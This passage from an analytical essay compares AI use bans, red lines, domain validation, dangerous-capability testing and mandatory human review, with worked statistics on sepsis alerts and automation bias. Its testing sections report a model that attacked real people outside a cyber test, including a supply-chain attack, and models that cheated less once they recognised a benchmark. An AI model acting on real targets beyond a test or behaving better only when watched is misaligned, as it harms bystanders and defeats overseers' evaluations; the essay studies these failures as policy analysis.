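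These laws have a gap, because people can get something very like therapy from products that aren't sold as therapy. Many of the laws don't cover general chatbots such as ChatGPT, according to an Associated Press story in Newsday. Illinois also exempts self-help materials that don't claim to offer therapy. Some therapy apps have blocked users in states with bans, and those users may turn to a general chatbot that no clinician helped design. A ban that covered every comforting conversation would close the gap, but it would be very hard to enforce and would restrict a lot of ordinary speech.

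### Would a better system make the ban unnecessary?

A legislature can ban a use of AI because the technology doesn't work, or because the use would be wrong even if it did. The difference matters more as AI improves, because improvement can remove only the first reason.

Emotion recognition is the main example of a technology banned because it doesn't work. According to Recital 44 of the EU's AI Act, which gives the reasons for the ban, these systems have limited reliability because people express emotions so differently across cultures and situations. In its *Comments to Dutch DPA on Emotion Recognition Prohibition Under EU AI Act*, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American advocacy group, argues that reading emotions from outward signs is probably impossible, because people often look calm or amused when they are angry.

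The recital also cites the intrusiveness of these systems and the power that employers and schools have over people. Those objections would remain even if the technology became reliable. A future system might combine a worker's face, voice and messages and judge her mood as well as a close colleague could. A manager with a perfect emotion reader could find out which workers resented him, and they would have no way to hide it. Vidushi Marda and Ella Jakubowska, writing for the rights group ARTICLE 19 and for EDRi, call the technology both scientifically dubious and inconsistent with human rights.

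The exceptions in the EU's law fit the argument about power better than the argument about accuracy. The EU allows emotion recognition software for medical and safety purposes, even though software that can't read emotions in an office won't be able to read them in a clinic. Illinois, by contrast, bars even licensed therapists from letting AI detect a client's emotions or mental state.

Social scoring is wrong even if it works. A city could lower residents' scores for unpaid parking fines, then refuse public housing to people with low scores, even though every fine was recorded correctly. According to Recital 31 of the EU AI Act, such scoring excludes people and violates their dignity, in part because it punishes them in settings unrelated to what they did. More accuracy doesn't solve this, and might make it worse by leading more agencies to use the score. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red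 Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that credit checks and fraud detection remain legal if they use relevant data and proportionate safeguards.

Crime prediction raises both objections. Suppose 100 people in a city of 100,000 will commit a serious crime next year, and software identifies 90 of them. If it also wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, that adds 999 innocent people, and only about one in twelve of those flagged will commit a serious crime. If a better version still identifies the 90 but wrongly flags only one in 10,000 of the others, there are about ten false alarms, and nine in ten of those flagged will commit a serious crime. An improvement of that size would remove most of the objection about error, but the police would still be treating people as criminals before they had done anything.

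Reliability critics therefore take a risk when they defend a ban mainly by pointing to errors. If errors are the only problem, premarket approval is the better rule, since it keeps out products that fail and admits any that later succeed. The Illinois law offers no way to gain approval. Only a person can hold a therapist's license there, so a chatbot that outperformed human therapists in every trial would still be illegal.

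### Lines that no system may cross

Progress strengthens the case for red lines, by contrast, because the danger they address grows as models become more capable. The best-known proposal is the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which two nonprofits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched at the UN in September 2025. It calls on governments to agree on international red lines, with strong enforcement, by the end of 2026.

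More than 300 prominent people have signed the call, including 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award, computing's highest honor. The signatories include Hinton, Bengio and Russell, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's head of information security, Jason Clinton. Some reliability critics also signed, including Marcus and Kate Crawford, who cofounded the AI Now Institute. Narayanan, Kapoor and Raji are not among the signatories featured on the call's website.

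The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* offers only examples of red lines and leaves the final list to scientists and diplomats, so Marcus and Crawford did not have to accept any particular one. Some of the examples are bans on uses, such as mass surveillance or systems that pose as humans. Others concern what models can do. They would forbid the uncontrolled release of AI that could disrupt critical infrastructure, the deployment of AI that helps people develop weapons of mass destruction, and AI that can copy or significantly improve itself without explicit human authorization. They would also forbid building a system that people could not shut down immediately if they lost control of it.

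Several of these ideas come from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Western and Chinese scientists. Its *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), agreed in Beijing, called on governments to enforce red lines through national regulation and international cooperation. Bengio, Russell and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao signed it. Besides self-copying and self-improvement, the statement covered seeking power, helping to develop weapons of mass destruction, carrying out serious cyberattacks autonomously, and deceiving developers or regulators about any of these.

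The Future of Life Institute's shorter and more drastic *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025) calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until most scientists agreed that developers could build superintelligence safely and control it, and until the public strongly supported building it.

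The statement has more than 71,000 signatures. No reliability critics were among the ten names at the top, which included Hinton, Bengio and Russell, as well as Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, and Susan Rice, who was President Obama's national security adviser.

### Too vague to enforce?

Ball, who also criticized compute thresholds, thought the superintelligence statement was counterproductive. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI and had signed the statement, describes the argument that followed in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*.

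Ball argued that only global coordination could stop everyone from building superintelligence, and that a body able to do that would have dangerous power. He also worried about the condition that the technology first be shown to be safe, because he couldn't see how existing research could continue under such a ban. He said he would have kept quiet about a statement that simply opposed ever building superintelligence.

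The writer Scott Alexander replied that people can declare a shared goal before they agree on a plan, and asked why even Ball's version of the ban would be worse than doing nothing. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, pointed out that campaigners called for a ban on child labor without first defining "child" or "labor". In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in*, he says that the legal wording should wait until there is enough political will for a ban.

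Tegmark is right that people can campaign for a ban before its details are settled. Nobody had to decide which images count as realistic, or what safeguards a company should have, before objecting to software that undresses people. The EU's ban on intimate images needed a very long recital to explain those details, even though its subject is far simpler.

But Ball replied that restrictions on child labor are much easier to put into practice, and he is right too. An inspector can see children working in a factory, but there is no agreed test for whether a model will outperform every human at almost everything. Even if there were, a developer whose model passed it would already have broken the ban. Treaty drafters therefore have good reason to use compute ceilings instead, despite the problems with counting compute.

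Narrower red lines are easier to define, but whether a model crosses one can depend on more than the model. One of the call's examples is AI that finds and exploits unknown software flaws systematically faster than defenders can repair them. Whether Anthropic's Mythos crosses that line depends partly on how quickly hospitals and power companies install updates. The same model could cross the line one year but not the next, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that safety is not a property of the model alone.

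Supporters of red lines reply that AI companies already use something similar. OpenAI, for example, has committed to halting development of a model with a critical level of hacking ability until it has specified adequate safeguards. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, leading companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk. But the organizers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* concede that nothing stops a company from setting its thresholds too high or not setting them at all, so they want common rules.

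They suggest that an international body could check compliance, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear facilities. They also cite the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose inspectors have overseen the destruction of more than 72,000 metric tons of declared weapons. A model's abilities are harder to inspect than a stockpile of nerve gas, which inspectors can weigh and watch workers destroy. If a test fails to bring out a dangerous ability, that doesn't prove that the model lacks it.

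### Weapons that choose their own targets

Both groups have reason to want a ban on autonomous weapons. A drone that picks its own targets might mistake a farmer's shovel for a rifle, the kind of error that reliability critics fear. Catastrophic-risk advocates have more reason to fear drones that work well, because a small group could use thousands of them to kill on a scale that once required an army.

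The EU AI Act doesn't cover military systems, so any ban on them has to come from elsewhere. The example in the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* would forbid weapons that kill people without meaningful human control and clear human accountability. The call describes this as a red line, but it works as a ban on a use. It would still be needed if the weapons were more accurate, because somebody would have to answer for each decision to kill even if a drone never mistook a civilian for a soldier.

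Enforcement would be difficult because the same drone might fly with or without a person approving each strike. An inspector who examined the drone might not be able to tell which way an army had used it.

Some pressure for limits has come from inside the industry. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to remove restrictions on fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance from a $200 million contract with the US Department of War. More than a thousand Google and OpenAI employees then urged their own companies to keep the same limits.

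Limits on autonomous weapons appeal to both reliability critics and catastrophic-risk advocates, but governments have discussed them at UN meetings in Geneva for more than a decade without concluding a binding treaty. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for one by 2026. The talks work by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement, and both the United States and Russia have resisted binding rules.

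The table applies both kinds of rule to four systems.

| System | Would a use ban cover it? | Would a red line cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Software that reads call center workers' emotions | Yes in the EU, however accurate it is | No |
| A general chatbot that a user treats as a therapist | Probably not in Illinois, if its maker doesn't offer it as therapy | No |
| A frontier model that could attack a power grid by itself | Not until someone uses it for an attack | Yes, if governments adopt a line on that ability |
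| A drone that kills without human control | Yes, if governments adopt the proposed prohibition | Only if the line forbids building drones that can do this |

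## Testing for the job and testing for danger

Most AI systems aren't covered by a use ban or red line, so somebody has to test what they do. Suppose a company builds a sepsis alarm for hospitals on top of a frontier model. Reliability critics would ask for domain validation, which means testing the alarm on the task, patients and setting it is meant for. Catastrophic-risk advocates would ask for a dangerous-capability evaluation of the underlying model, to see whether it could, for example, break into the hospital's computers or help somebody make a weapon.

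| | Domain validation | Dangerous-capability evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| What goes in | The finished product, with people like those it will affect | The underlying model, often with its safeguards off and extra tools attached |
| What testers measure | How often it is right, and whether its users decide better | The most harmful thing they can get it to do, or how much it helps a person do harm |
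| What counts as passing | Doing the job well enough, ideally better than current practice | Failing at the dangerous task, or staying below a set threshold |
| What a pass permits | Use for that purpose in that setting | Release, or release with lighter safeguards |

A high score is good news on the first test and bad news on the second.

### What a sepsis alert is worth

External validation means testing a model on data from outside the organization that built it. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) did this for Epic's sepsis tool in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They compared the tool's alerts with the sepsis cases that occurred across 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan.

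Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those hospitalizations, a prevalence of 6.6%. At a setting within Epic's recommended range, the tool raised an alert in 6,971 of them, or 18.1%. It caught 843 of the sepsis cases, which gives a sensitivity (the share of real cases it found) of 33%. Those three percentages are enough to work out what share of the alerts were true:

true alerts = (sensitivity × prevalence) / alert rate = (0.33 × 0.066) / 0.181 ≈ 0.12

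A nurse would therefore have had to check about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Even that ratio overstates the tool's usefulness, because doctors had already given timely antibiotics to all but 183 of the 843. Only about one alert in 38 was for a patient whom the staff were late in treating.

Accuracy alone would have hidden this. The tool was correct for about 80% of hospitalizations, but a tool that never raised an alert would have been correct for about 93%, because most patients don't have sepsis. Researchers often report the area under the curve (AUC) instead. This is the chance that the tool gives a random patient with sepsis a higher score than a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The tool scored 0.63 at Michigan and between 0.47 and 0.83 in several outside studies, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical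 Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

Epic had reported better figures, and one of the Michigan researchers accepted that its analysis wasn't wrong. He explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, while his team used a clinical definition of when it began. A law that required validation without defining what counts as a case would let each seller choose the definition that suited it.

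Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can train further on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. It was clearly better than the old version, with an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 at the same hospitals. To compare the sites, the researchers set each site's alert threshold so that the tool caught 60% of cases.

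| Health system | Patients with sepsis | False alarms among other patients | Share of alerts that were true | Score needed to trigger an alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 17% | 13% | 14 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 12% | 26% | 29 |
| Emory | 3.5% | 6% | 25% | 37 |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 4% | 20% | 35 |

MetroHealth had the lowest rate of false alarms, but its alerts were correct less often than Oregon's because sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth. The last column matters more to a hospital about to switch the tool on. With Emory's threshold of 37, Michigan would have had fewer false alarms but missed many of the cases that its own threshold of 14 caught.

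The figures also exclude patients who developed sepsis in the first hour without a blood count available, because Epic advises against relying on the tool in those circumstances. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases. More than 100 health care organizations were still using the old version of the tool in August 2025.

### Testing the people who use it

Wong and colleagues measured the accuracy of the tool's predictions, and they note that their study can't show whether the tool saves lives. A better prediction helps only if somebody acts on it. To find out whether the tool saves lives, researchers need a prospective trial, ideally randomized, which follows patients forward from a chosen date. A cheaper first step is to run the tool in shadow mode, where it scores live patients but the staff don't see the scores.

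Tarabichi and colleagues ran a randomized trial of a sepsis alert in MetroHealth's emergency department in 2019. For half the patients, the alert appeared in the record and notified a pharmacist. Those patients received antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for the others. A predictor's usefulness may therefore depend on whether the right person gets its alerts, as well as on its accuracy.

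With a chatbot, the user also decides what to tell the software. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache, and asked what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Each person used one of three AI models or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use, such as a search engine.

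Given the full scenario, the models by themselves named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. But people using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%, no better than the control group. Users often left out important details and didn't always pick the right answer from the possibilities a model offered.

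The models in that trial (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) all date from 2024, and the participants were acting out an illness. Current models are far more capable and may draw out more of what users leave unsaid. To find out, somebody would have to repeat the trial with real people, because when the researchers had a second AI model play the patient, the results didn't predict how badly people would do.

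### What the FDA asks of AI devices

The FDA regulates much medical AI as a device, under much lighter rules than those for drugs. Most AI devices reach the market through the 510(k) process, in which the company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The FDA has a separate route for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk. It reserves full premarket approval, which normally requires clinical trials, for the riskiest devices.

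A company can often show equivalence by running its software on stored scans. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker et al., 2025) reviewed the public summaries of 903 AI devices and found a clinical performance study for 505 of them. The summaries for another 218 stated that no such study had been done. Only 41 of the studies were prospective, and only 12 were randomized.

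That isn't always worrying. A few hundred stored X-rays with known measurements may be enough to test software that measures the width of a bone. Stored records would be much less useful for testing a sepsis alarm, because its value depends on how a busy nurse responds to it.

Generative AI is harder to fit into this system because its answers vary. No device on the market yet uses it in a regulated way, according to MedTech Dive. On August 18, 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on how it might regulate such devices, with 26 questions for the public.

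The paper sorts a device's functions by how independently they act and by how much harm a wrong output could do. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) lists the levels of independence as non-directive information, information that directs an action, supervised action and fully autonomous action. A chatbot that lists common causes of a rash would rank low on both measures. If it told a user with chest pain to stay at home, it would still only be giving information, but that information would direct an action, and a mistake could kill. Software that changed a patient's insulin dose by itself would rank high on both.

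Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) reports that the FDA is considering what it calls a "competency-based approach" to testing, similar to how the medical profession assesses doctors. A device would first go through benchmark tests outside the clinic, and the company would then confirm the results with clinical evidence. The developer of a foundation model could also file information about it with the FDA for device makers to rely on. The filing would not authorize any medical use, according to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), and each device maker would still have to show that its own product was safe and effective.

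The FDA received more than 500 comments with contradictory advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), the largest American business lobby, likes the two axes but complains that neither companies nor reviewers could tell where a given device belongs on them. The FDA had said that adding "talk to your doctor" doesn't make an answer less directive. The Chamber agrees, but also wants positive criteria and worked examples. It wants the FDA to count the harm of sending healthy people to hospital as well as that of keeping sick people at home. It also fears that companies will design products to fall just inside a more lightly regulated category.

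The Chamber also dislikes the word "competency", because it suggests that software has a doctor's general ability. The Chamber wants the FDA to test each task a device is supposed to perform, such as recognizing when a patient needs urgent care, and record where the device fails. Reliability critics have been asking for nearly the same thing. They would probably disagree with the Chamber's request that a high risk score not automatically lead to a stricter review.

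Lawyers have raised the more basic question of whether the FDA has authority over devices that can do a doctor's work, since regulating doctors is not its job, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*. FDA Law Blog's *Regulating a Moving Target* notes that the discussion paper doesn't address the FDA's legal powers. In the blog's view, the ideas for review before sale fit existing processes, but the ideas for monitoring afterwards may need new authority. Monitoring is what would catch a tool getting worse after an update.

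### Looking for the worst a model can do

A dangerous-capability evaluation begins with elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can. Testers may start by removing the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests, because a determined attacker might do the same. They give it tools such as a web browser or a programming environment, try many ways of wording the task, and let it try again when it fails. If they skip any of these steps, they may underestimate what the model can do.

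Repeated attempts make a very large difference. If a model has a 5% chance of breaking into a computer on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of 50 attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 0.92

A success rate too low for a useful product can still make a weapon dangerous. A hospital can't use a sepsis alarm that works one time in 20, but an attacker can tolerate 49 failures if nobody notices them.

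Testers can also underestimate a model by choosing the wrong tests. Epoch AI's *are mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* explains why some people thought Anthropic's Mythos Preview was no better at hacking than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Some of the results behind that view came from an earlier version of Mythos Preview, which was about as good as GPT-5.5. Others came from benchmarks where both models scored close to the maximum, so the tests couldn't measure the gap between them.

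A model that contains a lot of information about weapons may still not be much help to someone trying to get a weapon. Uplift studies measure that help directly. Researchers give two groups the same task, let only one use the model, and compare the results. Without the control group, they couldn't tell how much the model helped beyond what a textbook or search engine would have provided.

Hong and colleagues (2026) ran one of the largest, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that resemble steps in constructing a virus. Of those who could use AI models, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. For example, 69% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the internet-only group,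 though the difference could have been chance. Only about nine people in the whole study finished the core tasks, so the study could easily have missed a real effect.

As in the medical chatbot trial, the models contained much more knowledge than their users managed to get out of them. That gap is disappointing for patients but reassuring for anyone worried about bioweapons. The reassurance may be temporary, because the models date from mid-2025.

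AI companies use such results to judge whether a model has reached one of the thresholds in their safety frameworks and needs stronger safeguards. Anthropic, for instance, had teams of experts use Claude Mythos 5.2 on difficult biology and chemistry problems before it released the model in November. According to the company's account, quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days. The equivalent estimate for the earlier Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. Thirteen of the 16 participants in one scenario and 14 of 16 in the other said they could not have finished within the 16 hours allowed without Mythos 5.2. But no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model was poor at identifying which ideas were new.

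Estimates by graders and participants are weaker evidence than a comparison with a control group, because people are bad at guessing how they would have done without help. Anthropic decided that the model had not reached its second threshold for chemical and biological weapons. Mowshowitz agreed but asked what number would have changed the decision. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes updates to the company's thresholds for biological and chemical weapons and for automated AI research, so the company can change the thresholds its own models are tested against.

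### What outside testers have found

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, measures ability by the length of the tasks a model can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that the model is predicted to complete half the time. In March 2025, the best models had a horizon of about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had reached up to 27 hours by November 2026 on harder tasks with checkable answers. They estimated that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

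The models did worse when a task called for judgment. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor welcomed the change to more open-ended tests and said the results didn't surprise him.

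METR also examined Mythos 5.2 before release, using customer-level access and some information from Anthropic. METR (2026) called the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on checkable tasks but thought it unlikely that it could fully automate AI research. Anthropic could edit METR's summary before METR approved it.

METR saw much more for a later study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI is speeding up the company's own research. But METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence the testers found most informative, on the grounds that it might help competitors. That is a fair reason, but it means outsiders have to take the conclusions largely on trust, whereas a sepsis study can publish its results for every hospital.

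The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has studied more than 30 frontier systems, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. In July 2026, one of its tests did real harm. AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with Anthropic's cyber safeguards off and internet access deliberately on. In nine of 43 runs, the model acted outside the test in ways that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI no longer leaves internet access on by default in these tests.

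In one case the model attempted a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people will install. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, simulated the situation to find out why. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated people inside the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where it answered, when the researchers asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models.

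### When the model recognizes the test

Mythos 5 wrongly took real people for part of a test. Mistaking a test for a real situation would be safer, but testers worry most about a model that correctly recognizes a test and behaves better because of it. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that when the institute tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether it behaves as its developer intends) in 96% of cases.

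A model can consider whether it is being tested without acting on that thought. Anthropic examined the model's internal workings in its own tests and found that awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, complains that the company didn't report how the model's behavior changed. Without that information, nobody can say how far to discount a good result.

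In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, another LessWrong contributor, peralice (2026), tried to measure the change with a programming task designed to tempt models into cheating. Fable 5.2, the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards, cheated in 34% of runs. When the instructions said the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behavior, the figure fell to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same sentence made almost no difference (57% and 53%). The experiment took a couple of days and peralice called it very tentative, but a drop as large as Fable 5.2's is hard to attribute to chance.

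Car regulators have dealt with a cruder version of this problem. In 2015 they discovered that Volkswagen had programmed its diesel cars to run cleaner during emissions tests than on the road, and Europe later began measuring emissions on the road as well. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* similarly argues for keeping tests before an AI system's release but relying more on gradual release, live monitoring and repeated authorization. But AISI's own tests indicate that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are getting weaker.

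Whether a model recognizes a test matters less when the test measures ability than when it measures behavior. If a model writes working attack code, it has that ability whether or not it recognized the test. But if it fails, testers now have to ask whether it was trying. A sepsis tool like Epic's can't recognize a test, but one built on a frontier model might, so reliability critics may face this problem too.

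### Two passes and two bills

A domain test mostly goes wrong when the setting changes. If a hospital admits sicker patients or its nurses get used to ignoring the alarm, last year's result no longer applies. A danger test is less tied to any one place, since it measures what a model can do for anyone, anywhere. It goes wrong when the testers don't try hard enough, or when the model behaves differently because it detects that it is being tested.

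Passing either test is therefore very weak evidence of passing the other. A sepsis alarm could do well at all four of Wong's health systems even if its underlying model could hack well enough to shut down a hospital. A small model that couldn't hack anything could still miss two thirds of sepsis cases. The two tests may also examine different things, because the hospital needs to test the product with its safeguards on, while danger testers often want them off. Those safeguards can also make the product worse at its job. A model that refuses questions about dangerous microbes will pass more danger tests, but it may also refuse to help a hospital laboratory identify an infection.

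A law could require both tests, but their costs would grow in different ways. Danger tests have to cover each new frontier model. Only a handful of companies make those models, but testing them takes time. When Hong and colleagues published their laboratory study in February 2026, the models it tested were already out of date. A regulator could require quick automated tests for every release and reserve large human studies for models that did alarmingly well on them, though the quick tests might miss something.

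Domain validation has to cover each use, and often each place. Suppose a hospital wants to know the sensitivity of its sepsis alarm to within five percentage points, with the usual 95% confidence. If the true figure is about 60%, the number of sepsis cases it needs is

*n* = 1.96² × 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.05² ≈ 369

MetroHealth and the Oregon hospital each saw between four and five usable cases a day during Wong's study, so either could finish in about 12 weeks, mostly with data it already collects. That is a modest amount of work for a large hospital, but nearly 200 organizations use one of this tool's two versions, and a hospital may have dozens of AI products. Sellers could share the work by running one study across several similar hospitals. Device makers would not have to document the same foundation model repeatedly under the FDA's proposal for files on these models.

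Small hospitals would have the most trouble. One that sees a single case of sepsis a day would need about a year to collect 369 cases, and Epic might update the tool before then.

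## Mandatory human review of AI decisions

A hospital that can't test its sepsis alarm properly may rely on its nurses and doctors to notice when the alarm is wrong. Many lawmakers similarly require that a person check an AI system's output before it affects anyone, or at least be able to overrule it. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes this as the default safeguard for AI in American government, from the White House's policy framework to new state bills.

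Reliability critics have good reason to like mandatory human review, because it puts a person between a faulty system and the people it could harm. But a reviewer who trusts the software too much won't catch its mistakes.

### Who reviews, when, and with what power

The oldest of the main rules is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, according to GDPR.eu's *Art. 22 GDPR Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*. A bank could let software reject loan applications by itself only if this was necessary for a contract, a law authorized it, or the applicant had explicitly consented.

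Even if an exception applied, the bank would need safeguards, which may include a right to human intervention, as Ireland's Data Protection Commission explains in *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*. The reviewer would look at the rejection only afterwards, and only if the applicant asked. Lawyers disagree about whether Article 22 prohibits automated decisions outright or only lets people object to them, a dispute that Thouvenin, Früh and Henseler (2022) examine in *Article 22 GDPR on Automated Individual Decision-Making*. If it only lets people object, a bank can automate all its decisions and involve a reviewer only when someone complains.

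The EU AI Act's rule on human oversight covers high-risk systems, such as hiring software, and will apply to most of them from December 2027. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, companies must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output in any particular situation, and halt the system with a stop button or something similar. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

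Neither article requires a person to review every decision. The Act comes closest for systems that identify people at a distance, such as by their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, though EU or national law can waive this for police and border control.

The California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024) is much more specific. If a doctor asks a health insurer to pay for a scan, the insurer may use software to help assess the request, but the software may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may decide that the patient doesn't need the scan. That person must consider the requesting doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. The reviewer therefore makes the decision before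 any refusal, rather than only having the power to overrule the software.

If the insurer refuses a request, it must explain why and give the doctor the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible. The California Medical Association sponsored the bill and called it the "Physicians Make Decisions Act" in *CMA bill to ensure health plan use of AI doesn't interfere* (2024). Doctors have their own interest in the bill, since they would like insurers to refuse their requests less often.

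A 2025 Texas bill, *S.B. No. 815*, as introduced, would have barred insurers' reviewers from using AI as the "sole basis" for refusing care. The Illinois rule on AI-written treatment plans is stricter because a therapist must approve every plan.

### Green's objection

Ben Green, a public policy professor at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he argues that people can't do the job these policies give them, and that the policies therefore make things worse by legitimizing flawed tools.

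Suppose a benefits agency wants software that predicts which claimants are cheating, and critics object that it is often wrong. The agency justifies buying it by promising that an official will make every final decision. If the official then approves nearly everything the software suggests, the agency has silenced its critics without protecting anyone. When an innocent claimant loses her benefits, the seller can blame the official, who can blame the software.

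The arrangement is also odd because governments often adopt algorithms to make up for human failings, then ask people to correct the algorithms, as Green and Kak (2021) point out in *The False Comfort of Human Oversight as an Antidote to A.I. Harm*.

Green particularly criticizes rules that cover only "solely" automated decisions, like Article 22. An agency can escape such a rule by having a clerk click "approve". SB 1120 is harder to escape on paper, since the doctor has to consider the patient's record. But an insurer's doctor with hundreds of requests to review could still glance at the software's suggestion and sign.

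### What the experiments found

Automation bias, or overtrust in automated systems, is easy to produce in an experiment. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms, each with a suggested grade supposedly from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists graded 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

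Training doesn't reliably prevent this. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomized trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six suggestions. Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. If both groups did equally well on the three cases where everyone got sound advice, the doctors given flawed advice scored about 23 points lower than the others on the remaining three. The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether a flawed assistant is worse than none.

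Reviewers can also pass on an AI system's biases. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people screen resumes in a simulated hiring task. For each job, participants had four minutes to read five resumes and pick three people to interview. The main candidates were about equally qualified, and their names and club memberships signaled their race. Without AI, or with AI recommendations that favored neither group, participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When the recommendations favored one group, participants favored it too, up to 90% of the time. People are more tempted to follow a recommendation when the candidates are equally good, so the study may overstate how far they would follow a bad one, though many real shortlists are also full of similar candidates.

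*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Several of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task, while all four of the others used experts on work like their own. But experts can show the bias too, as the radiologists in the mammogram study did while doing a familiar job.

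Experts also make the opposite mistake of overruling a system that is right. Medical Economics reports that highly trained people, including physicians, are especially prone to distrust algorithms, even after hearing that an algorithm is more accurate. It cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which doctors working with AI did no better than the AI alone.

### How many errors get through

Suppose an agency's software makes *N* decisions and gets a share *e* of them wrong. Reviewers have time to check a share *r* of the decisions, chosen at random, and catch a share *c* of the errors in those they check. The number of errors left is

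*N* × *e* × (1 − *r* × *c*)

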